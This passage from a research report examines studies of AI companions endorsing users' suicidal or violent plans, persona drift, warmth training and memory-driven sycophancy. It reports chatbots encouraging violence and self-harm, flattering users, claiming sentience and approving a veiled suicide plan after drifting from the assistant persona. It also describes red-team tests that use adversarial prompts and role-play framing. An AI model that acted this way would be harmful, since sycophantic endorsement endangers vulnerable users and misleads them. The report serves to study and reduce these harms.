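Sarai showed a similar contrast between suicide and violence, objecting to Chail's death but not to the Queen's. This may be because developers have put more visible effort into responding to suicidal users, with hotline referrals and prewritten messages. But the difference could also come from a few unusual users. Only two of the 19 people sent five or more messages with violent thoughts, and only three sent that many with suicidal ones.

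### The 17% and the 33.3%

The study reports two different figures for encouragement of violence, 17% of cases in the text and 33.3% in a chart caption. The summary on the researchers' website, which cites the published conference version, also lists 33.3%, with 16.7% for discouragement.

The paper's formula helps to settle which is right. To steady estimates from small counts, the researchers added two imaginary cases to each group and assumed that these behaved like the average message in the logs. If the chatbot encouraged violence after *s* of *n* disclosures, and the background chance of such a message is *p*, the estimate is (*s* + 2*p*) / (*n* + 2). For encouragement of violence, *p* is close to zero. With 28 cases out of 82, the estimate is 28/84, or 33.3%. With 14 cases it is 14/84, or 16.7%, which rounds to 17%. The sentence in the text therefore most likely attaches the discouragement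 figure to the wrong verb, and 33.3% is the one to use. (The counts in brackets in the table come from working this formula backwards.)

A bigger uncertainty in both figures is that people reviewed all the users' messages about suicide and violence, but not all the chatbot's replies. The percentages for the replies therefore rely on the labelling model. When people checked ten flagged messages for each code, they confirmed only three of the ten for encouraging violence, three for discouraging it and three for encouraging self-harm. One of the doubtful messages was about running wild with quantum physics and blowing up "fake worlds for fun".

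If the same error rate applied here, the 28 cases of encouragement would fall to about eight, or one disclosure in ten. The labels are probably more accurate than that right after a real threat, and the check covered only ten messages, but the true figure could still be well below a third. The finding that the chatbot discouraged violence less often than self-harm is more reliable, because correcting for false alarms would lower the count for violence more than the count for self-harm.

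The disclosures also aren't independent. A user in crisis may write three violent messages in a row, and one bad reply after the third would then count as a bad reply to all three.

### A sample chosen for harm

These percentages can't be applied to chatbot users in general because, as Moore and colleagues warn, their participants are not a representative sample. Even among these participants, the 151 disclosures make up only about 0.04% of the logs, and Moore described these conversations to Futurism as "edge cases" within the group.

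Studying only people who came to harm can greatly inflate the estimated rate of encouragement. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people tell a chatbot about a harmful plan and it encourages 100 of them. If 20% of those it encourages come to harm, against 5% of the rest, then 20 encouraged people and 45 others are harmed. A researcher who studied only these 65 would find that the chatbot had encouraged 31% of them, about three times the true rate of 10%. The support group adds a further bias, because people join it when they believe a chatbot was at fault.

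The closest thing to a general figure comes from OpenAI, which found that 91% of replies about suicide met its standard, but this doesn't separate endorsements from other failings. Researchers outside the companies can avoid selection bias by sending prepared messages from simulated users. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) used this method to test Replika, which gave no harmful replies in the scenarios written for a user with an anxiety disorder but often reinforced the rigid self-control of simulated users with disordered habits.

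### Romantic messages and longer conversations

Moore and colleagues also found that conversations continued more than twice as long, on average, after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. This doesn't establish that romance keeps people talking, or that long romantic conversations wear down the safeguards.

For each message, the researchers counted how many more messages followed in the same conversation. They then fitted an equation of this form:

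log(messages remaining) = a + b × (1 if the message is romantic, otherwise 0) + c × (fraction of the conversation completed)

The fraction prevents comparing an early message with a late one, which naturally has fewer messages after it. But it also makes *b* reflect the length of the whole conversation, because at the same relative point, more messages remain only if the conversation is longer. Halfway through, 20 messages remain in a 40-message conversation and 200 in a 400-message one. The result mostly means that romantic messages occur in long conversations, and it would look much the same whether romance made the conversations long or developed because they were already long.

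Affectionate messages and longer conversations could also have a common cause. Someone who is lonely on a particular night may write more affectionately and stay longer. The median conversation in these logs had only 14 messages, and many of the short ones were presumably practical requests, which rarely include declarations of love. The equation doesn't separate changes within one relationship from differences between romantic and practical conversations. The researchers wrote that such topics "could promote or result from user over-engagement".

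A second result shows the order of events more clearly. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. The baseline is an average stretch of the logs, including everyday tasks, so part of the increase may only reflect that the conversation was already romantic.

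These findings don't measure whether safeguards weaken over time, because 151 disclosures, mostly from a few people, are too few to compare early and late replies reliably. The paper does suggest that safeguards against romance and claims of sentience may degrade over many turns. Those safeguards are different from a refusal to approve a killing, so a model could lose them and still refuse.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) uses the same chat logs to examine who influences whom. Users endorsed a delusion in 15.3% of their messages and chatbots in 28.6% of theirs. In the paper's statistical model, a delusional message from either side can make later ones from the other side more likely, with an effect that fades over time. The model fitted the logs far better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user than when it left that influence out (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988, where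 about 8 would be significant at the 5% level).

This is evidence that the chatbot's messages help predict what the user will say next, even after accounting for what the user has already said, which makes it harder to argue that the chatbot only echoed its users. But with more than 180,000 user messages, even a weak influence would produce a large statistic, so the result is evidence of a detectable influence but not necessarily a strong one. The study also did not assign the chatbot's replies at random, and something outside the conversation, such as a sleepless week, could have made both sides' messages stranger. Finally, the study is about beliefs, and a user can become surer that his chatbot is alive without becoming more likely to hurt anyone.

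### Conversations that Replika users shared

For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) downloaded six years of posts, up to March 2023, from Reddit's main forum for the companion app Replika. They used software to read the text in users' screenshots, which produced 35,390 excerpts, usually a few exchanges long, from 10,149 users.

Two researchers developed the categories by reading 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts, and GPT-4o labelled the rest. Overall, 29.3% of the excerpts contained harmful behaviour by Replika. The researchers found it in 454 of their 2,000, or 22.7%, so GPT-4o probably overcounted harm somewhat. Harassment and violence made up the largest category, at 34.3% of the harmful excerpts, and nearly half of that was sexual misconduct. Self-harm and suicide accounted for 304 excerpts, or 2.9% of the harmful ones and under 1% of all excerpts.

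Even those 304 aren't a count of endorsements. The category includes scenes in which Replika pretended to harm itself. It also includes replies that may have come from not understanding the user at all. In one, Replika asked what the user could do the next day as a treat, the user answered "die", and Replika said to be mindful and enjoy the moment. (The researchers reworded their examples to protect users' privacy, so these may not be Replika's exact words.)

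The study's most useful idea is to separate harm the companion started from harm the user started and the companion went along with. The researchers also distinguish direct from indirect involvement, which gives four roles.

| Role | Who starts it | What Replika does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator | Replika | Does the harm itself | Calls the user a failure |
| Instigator | Replika | Leads the user toward harm | Brings beer and cocaine into a role-play scene |
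| Facilitator | User | Joins in or offers help | Says it would be a pleasure to help a user who wants to drink heavily |
| Enabler | User | Approves, plays it down or fails to object | Answers a suicidal wish with "LETS DO IT!!!" |

Under this scheme, Sarai was an enabler, and Gemini was an instigator if the lawsuit by Gavalas's father is accurate. The distinction also matters for prevention, because training a companion never to bring up violence would not have changed Sarai's answer. Training a companion only to respond safely to users' plans might not stop it from inventing a mission itself.

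The "enabler" role is broader than endorsement because it also covers silence and changing the subject. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many excerpts belong to each role, so we can't tell from their data whether Replika more often suggested self-harm or went along with it.

Posted screenshots are also a selected sample. People post replies that are funny, touching or alarming, and few would share one that sensibly suggested calling a friend. Some users were also trying to provoke the app. In a popular challenge on the forum, they gave their Replika a virtual weapon to see what it would do. This selection could make harmful endorsement look more common than it is, but someone in serious danger may be the least likely to post the conversation, which could make it look rarer.

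The screenshot excerpts also don't show how long each user had been talking to the companion, so it is unclear whether the companion would have approved of harm from the start or stopped refusing as the relationship developed. They do show that Chail's Replika companion was not the only one to approve of harm in those years.

### What flattering advice does to people

The study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science*, which the California committee cites, is the strongest evidence that a chatbot's approval can change a person's mind, because it assigned people to chatbots at random. Its first part compared how 11 models and people answered questions in which someone described what they had done and asked for a judgement or advice. The models approved 49% more often than people did, so if people sided with the user 40 times in 100, the models would do so about 60 times.

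The second part was three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants. The researchers preregistered their predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data. Some participants responded to an imagined conflict, while others discussed a real one of their own with a chatbot. The researchers randomly gave each participant either a flattering response, which took their side, or one that didn't. After a single interaction, those who got the flattering response were more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

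Unlike the chat logs, the experiments can show that the replies caused the average difference between the two groups, because random assignment put similar people with similar quarrels in each. The experiments also found an effect without months of intimacy. If one flattering exchange with an unfamiliar chatbot can harden someone's position in a quarrel, a companion's approval might do so on the first day.

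This may be partly because people respond to fluent language as if it came from a mind. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that people may do this even when they know they are talking to a computer. Chail asked Sarai whether its love was only programming, but still valued its opinion of his plan.

But the experiments measured judgements and stated intentions. They didn't follow participants to see who apologised, and they didn't test relationships that lasted for months. For ethical reasons, nobody ran an experiment in which a chatbot approved of participants' plans to kill themselves or someone else.

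Endorsement could affect a person with a harmful plan more or less than it affects someone who has quarrelled with a sister. It may make little difference to a man who has already bought a weapon and chosen a date, but more to someone who is undecided and has nobody else to ask. The Belgian user's widow and the Raine family describe people who had come to rely on a chatbot more than on those around them, and approval from a chatbot that a person loves may count for more than approval from a test page. The *Science* study makes it plausible that endorsement influences a person with a plan, but it does not estimate how much.

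### Users who say a companion stopped them

Some users instead credit a companion with halting their suicidal thoughts. Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika for their 2024 paper *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, and about 3% (roughly 30 people) reported this effect. The students were lonelier than typical students, and many used Replika as both a friend and a therapist.

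These reports deserve to be taken seriously, because a companion is available at any hour and someone who would never call a hotline may still write to it. Chail also said that before he gave himself up, he remembered one of Sarai's replies about living.

The survey had no comparison group, however, so the students can't know what would have happened without Replika. Suicidal thoughts often pass, and someone who was talking to Replika when theirs passed may credit the app. A survey of users also misses people who left the app because it upset them and anyone who died.

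Thirty such reports do not cancel out the deaths in the court cases either. Thoughts of suicide are much more common than plans, and a companion might comfort many people who have the thoughts and still approve when one of them announces a date for suicide. The same tendency to agree warmly could produce both results. In that case, the average benefit across all users would be a poor measure of the danger to a person with a plan.

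### Testing whether endorsement changes an outcome

An endorsement caused a death or an attack if the event would not have happened, or not at that time, had the companion replied differently. Nobody can observe what would have happened in a single case, so courts and coroners have to infer it from what the person said, how fixed the plan was and what else was going wrong in the person's life. A reply that was one of several causes may still have been a necessary one.

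Adding more cases doesn't solve this by itself. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a million people tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts in a year, and one in a thousand of them would die by suicide whatever the chatbot wrote. There would be a thousand deaths with troubling chat logs, none of them caused by the chatbot's replies. Some of those logs would contain endorsements, and the families would have good reason to think the endorsements had been decisive.

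A randomized comparison could distinguish between the two possibilities without giving anyone a worse chatbot than the one already on sale. Companies routinely give different users different versions of a model, as Chai did when it measured retention. A company could introduce an improved safeguard for a random half of its users first. Among users who had disclosed a plan, it could then compare how often those in each half later came to harm.

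A trial would need about 78,000 people who had disclosed a plan in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harm from 1.5 in 1,000 with the old safeguard to 1 in 1,000 with the improved one. No support group can supply that many, though a large chatbot company might. The company would also have to find out what happened to people after they stopped writing, which chat logs don't record.

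Moore and colleagues call on companies to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers and public health authorities. They also ask for borderline cases, in which the pattern of use was worrying but nobody reported harm. Those cases would give researchers a comparison group that the 19 histories lack, made up of people who had similar conversations without reported harm.

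## How do intimacy and role-play change a model's answers?

Role-play can hide a real plan from a model, because a plan told in the language of a story looks like part of the story. Emotional conversations can also move a model away from the careful assistant character it was trained to play, and models trained to sound warmer agree more often with users who are wrong. All three effects can appear within a few messages. There is much less evidence that they build up over a long relationship.

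### A real plan told as a story

A language model playing a character writes what that character would plausibly say next. The company's description of the character comes first in the context, but it is short, and the conversation soon adds to it or overrides it. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) points out that a user can therefore, without meaning to, move the character into a role its designers never intended.

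"Role play with large language models" compares the model to an improvising performer, because it doesn't commit to a character in advance. Suppose a chatbot says it has thought of an object for a guessing game, and names the object when the player gives up. If the player asks it to redo that last answer, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. A companion's approval of a plan is likewise one of several replies that would have fitted the story so far. Safety training makes some of those replies less likely, but only if something in the text marks the plan as dangerous.

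In a hypothetical case, a user has spent weeks writing a story in which he plays a ferryman and his AI companion plays a queen on the far shore. One night he writes, "Tomorrow I cross the river for good." The queen would be overjoyed, so "I'll be waiting" is a natural reply within the story. But if the user means that he intends to die, that reply endorses his plan.

Suppose one in 1,000 such messages comes from someone with a real plan. Suppose also that the user wrote that morning, outside the story, that he was tired of everything, and that people with a real plan are 50 times as likely to write this as people without one. The chance that his plan is real then rises from 0.1% to about 5%. The queen's welcome is still the most plausible continuation, but a friend who saw a 5% chance of suicide would stop the game and ask whether he meant it. A model that did the same would interrupt about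 20 harmless stories for every real plan, which many users would find annoying. A model will do this only if its developers have trained it to treat a small chance of death as more important than continuing the story well.

Approving the ferryman's plan would be a missed refusal, even if the story took months to build. To check for erosion, a researcher could have the user drop the story at the same point and state the plan plainly. If the model then refuses, it had only failed to recognise the plan in the story. If it approves, the researcher could send the same words from a fresh account to see whether the history caused the approval.

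In real cases the story and the plan can be hard to separate. Chail identified as a Sith, a villain from *Star Wars*, and *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) lists role-play among the things that reinforced this identity. A model can also follow a story that nobody proposed. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), a study of the language in such conversations, argues that ChatGPT's last replies to Shamblin followed a story arc from its training data, in which a long struggle ends in a poetic and deserved death. The replies suited the mood of the conversation but did not address what was about to happen. This is an interpretation of the transcript, though, and ordinary sycophancy could have produced the same lines.

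### Finding the assistant among 275 characters

A general assistant plays a character even when nobody asks for role-play. Anthropic's study *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) likens the model to an author and the assistant to a character in the author's novel. Developers train the model to write this character as helpful, honest and harmless, but the model also learned to write many other characters from its original training text.

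In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant character inside three openly available models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. When a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers compared these activations across characters in four steps.

1. They drew up 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. They wrote five instructions for playing each role and 240 questions that different characters would answer differently.
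2. The model answered every question under every instruction, which made 1,200 answers per role. A second language model judged how fully each answer took on the role, and the researchers dropped those that didn't.
3. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in the remaining answers, which gave each role its own typical list of numbers.
4. They did the same for answers the model gave as its ordinary self, then subtracted the average of the fully played roles.

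The result, called the Assistant Axis, is a direction in the space of activations. A reply is higher on this axis the more its activations resemble the assistant's rather than those of other characters.

The researchers also used a standard statistical analysis to find the main dimension along which the roles differ. This dimension was very similar in all three models, with bards and ghosts toward one end and consultants and reviewers toward the other. The ordinary assistant was close to the consultants' end.

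To test whether this direction affects behaviour, the researchers added it to or subtracted it from the activations while the model was writing. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally answered that it was a language model developed in China. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it answered that it was born in São Paulo.

### Emotional conversations of up to 15 turns

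The researchers then measured how the models moved along the axis during conversations. They had other language models play users in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, something like therapy, and philosophical discussion of AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, each up to 15 turns long, without instructing the tested models to play a character. To make sure the results didn't depend on one simulated user's habits, they repeated the experiment with three different models as the user.

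All three tested models stayed close to the assistant end in coding and writing conversations but moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones. The messages before the replies farthest from that end included emotional disclosures, such as one from a user whose hands had shaken badly in a pottery class, and messages pressing the model to say what its existence felt like. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the models near the assistant end.

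This shows that an emotional conversation can shift a model without any trick or request for role-play. The average could fall over 15 turns for two reasons. Each emotional message might push the model a little further from the assistant's normal position, with the effects adding up. Or the model's position might depend mostly on the latest message, and users might write more emotionally as the conversation goes on. The invented figures below, in which 10 is the assistant's normal position, show how the two cases would differ.

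| Latest message | Position if pushes add up | Position if only the latest message counts |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 10 | 10 |
| Emotional | 8 | 5 |
| Emotional | 6 | 5 |
| Emotional | 4 | 5 |
| Practical | 4 | 10 |

If the pushes add up, the latest message should help to predict how far the model has just moved, whereas if only the latest message counts, it should predict the model's current position. Lu and colleagues tested both predictions on 15,000 user messages per model, using a numerical summary of each message's meaning. The latest message predicted the model's position well, with an R² (the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for) of 0.53 to 0.77. The R² for how far the model had moved since the previous turn was only 0.10.

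These results suggest that a practical question could bring the model most of the way back to the assistant role, which counts against the idea that every affectionate message weakens the assistant a little more. In one example from the study, Qwen began in the role of a dishonest broker and gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its position returned to the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated attempts. The return took more than one ordinary request, so the earlier text still seems to have had some influence.

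Sofroniew and colleagues identified directions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, for 171 emotion words, such as "loving" and "desperate". These directions mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the text the model was processing at that moment, and the researchers found no evidence of a lasting mood stored in its activations. If the model has no such mood, any effect of a user's months of affection would have to come from the text in its context.

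However, the R² figures don't rule out erosion. A user's latest message depends on the conversation before it, since few people tell a chatbot in their first message that nobody else understands them. The calculation also seems to have pooled all four kinds of conversation, so the latest message may have predicted the position partly by revealing whether the conversation was about code or grief. It could have missed a slow build-up within the emotional conversations. Sending the same message at the second turn and the fifteenth would be a better test, though it would still cover only a short chat without saved memory.

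### From drift to harmful answers

Persona drift isn't harmful in itself, because a model can safely play a poet or a ghost. To test whether a model behaves worse when it is further from the assistant persona, the researchers gave it one of the 275 roles and an unrelated question, then followed its answer with a harmful request. They did this for 2,750 openings. Both here and when testing a remedy, they measured harmful answers using adversarial prompts written to elicit them.

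The second reply was harmful more often when the first was further from the assistant end. The correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounted for roughly 15 to 27% of the variation. The role also mattered. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Harmful answers were very rare close to the assistant end. Leaving the assistant character seems to make harmful behaviour possible but not inevitable.

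This test created the distance by instructing the model to play a role, whereas in the longer conversations it came from emotional disclosure. So the correlation doesn't measure how often a model endorses a lonely user's plan after drifting. The only evidence on that is a few individual conversations.

In one conversation, a simulated user told Qwen about a traumatic experience they were afraid to share with anyone else. As the user became more isolated, Qwen supported their impulse to withdraw from society and wrote, "I will be with you forever". It also missed a possible reference to suicide. In another conversation, Llama at first responded to a user's growing attachment by saying its purpose was to assist. It later told the user, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before". When the user finally talked about leaving the world behind, Llama responded with approval and described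 this as leaving behind pain and heartache.

The Llama conversation looks a lot like erosion, since the model began cautiously, moved steadily away from the assistant persona and ended in endorsement. But the user's messages also changed, and the last ones were veiled. The study doesn't appear to have tested those messages in a new chat, so Llama might have failed to refuse them even without the long conversation. Because the user was simulated, the conversation also doesn't show how often this happens with real users.

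### Activation capping

If movement away from the assistant causes the bad replies, then preventing the movement should improve them. Lu and colleagues tried this with activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the Assistant Axis and adjusts the activations whenever they fall below it:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *v* is the direction of the axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position of *h* along that direction, and τ is the minimum. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Let *v* be (1, 0), so that the first number is the position on the axis, and let the minimum be 4. If the activations are (2, 5), the position is 2 below the minimum, so the formula adds 2 to the first number and gives (4, 5). If they are (6, 5), the position is already above the minimum, and nothing changes. The second number, which stands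 for everything else about the reply, stays the same in both cases.

The researchers capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They set the minimum at the 25th percentile of the models' earlier answers, which is about the average for assistant replies. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. This figure may slightly overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose the settings that did best on these tests. They report it only for Qwen and Llama.

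They also ran a test more relevant to companions, replaying the emotional conversations with capping and exactly the same user messages. Llama now treated the talk of leaving the world as a sign of serious distress, and Qwen encouraged the isolated user to connect with other people. Because the user's words were identical, this is good evidence that the model's position on the axis affected its replies, though it doesn't show that the length of the conversation had moved it there.

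Capping requires access to a model's activations, so only a company that runs the model could use it to protect users. The researchers say that putting it into everyday use is an open problem, and they don't claim that the capped replies were the best way to answer someone in crisis.

### Models trained to sound warmer

Companion makers often want a chatbot to be warm from the first message. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five models, from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, to test how warmth affects their answers (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, *Nature*, 2026). They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style. They instructed GPT-4o to preserve every fact but to validate the user's feelings and write "as if speaking directly to a trusted friend" (instructions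 printed in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, 2025).

After training on these rewritten replies, all five models made more mistakes. The rise was 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average was 7.43 points, from original error rates of 4 to 35% depending on the task. (The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models or conditions, since none of the four averages is that high.)

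The warm models were also more sycophantic. When a user added a wrong belief to a question, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and the gap grew to 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. In the paper's illustration, a user who is feeling down says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one sympathizes and agrees.

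Retraining itself can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, neutral style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth caused the damage rather than retraining itself.

The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.24 when they expressed admiration. Expressing closeness to the chatbot made no significant difference. On this evidence, a warm model poses more risk to a sad user than to an affectionate user. However, the closeness was only a sentence added to a factual question, which is a poor approximation of a romantic relationship lasting months.

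Models trained to be warm refused openly harmful requests about as often as the original models did. But someone who tells a companion about a plan may only want to hear that he is right, and a model that reliably refuses to give harmful instructions could still agree with him. The study tested factual beliefs, not plans, but it also found early evidence that warm models approve too readily when giving personal advice.

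Mistaken reassurance can also be dangerous when nobody intends harm. Business Standard reports that the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, sued OpenAI in October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to reduce her medication and hide this from her doctors before she died that February. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT. The article notes that the *Nature* study doesn't prove sycophancy caused her death.

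Warmth training, like choosing replies for engagement, affects a companion from the first conversation, so it can't explain why one would agree more in the tenth month than in the first. But the study also found that accuracy sometimes fell when the researchers left three models' weights unchanged and only added an instruction to be warm to the context, though the drops were smaller and less consistent. Affectionate text in the context might therefore have some effect of its own. The researchers didn't test whether hundreds of warm earlier replies would have a larger effect.

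### From small open models to commercial products

Outside researchers can read and alter the activations of open models, but not those of ChatGPT or Gemini. Open models are therefore good for studying how persona drift works, but not for estimating how often it happens in commercial products. *The Assistant Axis* tested three open models with between 27 and 70 billion weights, none of which was among the most capable when the study appeared. They ran without step-by-step reasoning or the separate filters that companies add. Ibrahim and colleagues expect many companion makers to keep using simple retraining methods like the one in their study, so companion apps may resemble these models more than the leading assistants do.

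Some evidence suggests that drift isn't limited to small models. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured it in 23 leading models from 10 organisations during long coding sessions. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Condensing the earlier history didn't reliably reset them. In the 15-turn study, by contrast, coding kept models close to their assistant persona. Much longer sessions may therefore have effects that short ones don't reveal. But the drift in *ContextEcho* was mainly in how models described themselves and in their writing style, which is weak evidence of whether they would still refuse a harmful plan.

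Training can also make a commercial model less likely to go along with an attached user. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the same message to Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after its training as an assistant. The user wrote that they had stopped talking to most people because only the AI really listened, and asked it not to object. Before the training, the reply expressed concern but also included a line about being honoured by the user's trust and the phrase "maintaining our special connection". After the training, the reply described the isolation as a warning sign. However, suppressing positive emotions such as "loving" in the model reduced sycophancy but made its replies harsher, according to *The Geometry of Yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong that summarises the same research.

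Current products differ greatly. Liao and colleagues simulated crisis conversations and counted how often a chatbot showed at least five instances of harmful behaviour within 20 turns.

| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
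| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The three Character.AI characters ran on the same model. The therapist did worst, and the friend did almost as badly as the bully. If the character descriptions were the main cause of the harm, the results should have differed more, so much of the problem probably lies in the model or the product around it.

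Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of its conversations, yet its rate of harmful replies was close to Character.AI's, so missing the danger was not the only problem. When the simulated user moved from suicidal thoughts to an explicit plan, the share of Grok's conversations with five or more harmful behaviours rose from 65% to 100%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 23.3% to 10%. The study can't show whether training, hidden instructions or filters caused this difference. A single OpenAI language model also judged all the conversations, including those with OpenAI's own product.

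## What does remembered history add?

The history that an app puts back into a companion's context can give the model three things: earlier messages whose pattern it can continue, saved facts about the user's life, and a settled picture of how the user and companion treat each other. The model may infer that picture, or the app may store it as a note.

Suppose a man writes to his companion, "It's going to be Saturday. Tell me you're with me." Without any history, the message is too vague to approve or oppose, and a careful model would ask what is happening on Saturday. Each kind of history could change the reply, for better or worse. (All the examples in the table are invented.)

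| What the context contains | How it could lead to approval | How it could lead to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier messages | He has announced dozens of decisions, and the companion answered "I'm with you" every time | The companion has twice asked him not to hurt anyone |
| Saved facts | "Is moving to a new flat soon", so Saturday looks like moving day | "Has talked about hurting his former boss" |
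| A picture of the relationship | "He needs me never to doubt him" | "He makes threats when he's lonely, and is glad later that I objected" |

Researchers have tested versions of all three, mostly by measuring how often a model agrees with someone about an ordinary matter. Agreeing that a user was right to skip a party is very different from approving a plan to kill someone, so these experiments show how history can affect a model but not how often it leads a model to endorse a harmful plan.

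### Two weeks of ordinary conversation

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real histories. For two weeks, 38 American students took their everyday questions to a chatbot that kept everything in one continuous conversation. They sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave these histories to five models and measured two kinds of sycophancy.

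To test the first kind of sycophancy, agreement, the researchers used ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each ended with a question such as "Was I wrong for not reacting more enthusiastically?" An answer counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers, and its labels matched the majority view of human reviewers 81.5% of the time.

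Each model answered with no history, with a student's real conversations, and with a memory profile, a summary of the student drawn from those conversations. It also answered after an equally long stretch of factual questions and writing tasks unrelated to the student.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no history | Points added by unrelated text | Points added by real conversations | Points added by a memory profile |
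|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 9 | 12 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | No reported rise | 2 | 33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 15 | 25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No reported rise | No significant change | No significant change |

The paper reports the increases as percentages, but its method calculates them in percentage points, so Gemini's 45% means a rise from about 30% of answers to about 75%.

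The unrelated text is relevant to the dispute over whether long conversations or affectionate ones weaken a model's safeguards. Gemini's rate rose by 9 points after the unrelated text and by 12 after the student's own conversations, so most of the second rise may have had little to do with the student. One possible reason is that the unrelated text also showed a chatbot repeatedly doing what someone asked, and Gemini continued that pattern. Llama's figures are less reliable because it answered some long contexts with nonsense and the researchers excluded more than a third of the real histories.

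Length can't explain the effect of the memory profiles, since a profile is shorter than the conversations it summarises. A profile may concentrate whatever makes a model sycophantic. But the researchers also told the model to personalise its answer when they gave it the profile, and they suspect this instruction mattered more than the facts about the student. If so, a company could produce much of the effect on a user's first day by adding one line to its own prompt.

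The second kind, perspective sycophancy, means presenting a subject from the user's point of view. Two of the models explained ten political topics with and without a student's history, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. History alone made no significant difference. The match improved only when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale when the inference was very accurate. By contrast, how accurately the same two models inferred a student's personality had no significant effect on how often they sided with the student.

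A companion may therefore be able to agree with a user without much information about him, but it would need that information to give him reasons in his own terms. For example, a reply telling Chail that he was well trained drew on what he had said about himself.

The users were students who used a general assistant for coursework, recipes and advice, not people in love with a character. Jain and colleagues expect stronger effects over a longer period, but they didn't test one. The GPT 5.1 result also suggests that the effect isn't inevitable.

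### Saved facts that invite agreement

A memory profile mixes many facts together. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested particular facts with particular questions. Each of its 500 test cases pairs saved memories, ten on average, with a new question from the same imaginary user. In 200 cases, the memories include a belief or self-image that should not affect the answer. In another 200, a memory from one part of the user's life could intrude on an unrelated question. The remaining 100 test whether the model can still use a memory when it should.

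A language model wrote the first versions of the memories and questions. A search program then varied them repeatedly, kept the versions that made three other models fail, and tested the best ones on more models. The researchers added harmless extra memories to make the lists look realistic, and people reviewed every case. One set of instructions in the paper gives an example of the failure they were looking for, in which an answer recommends mounted animals for a lodge because the user believes taxidermy is honourable.

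Each of 18 models answered every sycophancy and intrusion question three times, and failed the case if any of the three answers was bad. The median failure rate was almost 98% for sycophancy and 53% for intrusion. Models answered only once in the cases where they should have used a memory, and the median failure rate for those was 16.5%.

| Model | Intrusion, any of three answers | Sycophancy, first answer only | Sycophancy, any of three answers |
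|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 36% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 69.5% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 68.5% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 95.5% | 100% |

The rates are high partly because the search program kept the cases that caused failures. Pulipaka and colleagues think the sycophancy cases resemble real use, but we can't estimate from a collection selected this way how often saved memories cause failures in an average week.

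Counting a case as a failure if any of three answers fails also raises the rates, but by less than it would if the tries were independent. If GPT-5.2 had a 36% chance of failing each try independently, it would fail at least once in three tries 74% of the time (1 − 0.64³). The actual figure was 59%, because the model tended to fail repeatedly on the same cases and pass repeatedly on others. Bad replies probably cluster in a similar way in real relationships. One user's memories and questions might draw repeated bad replies, while another user who sends just as many messages gets none.

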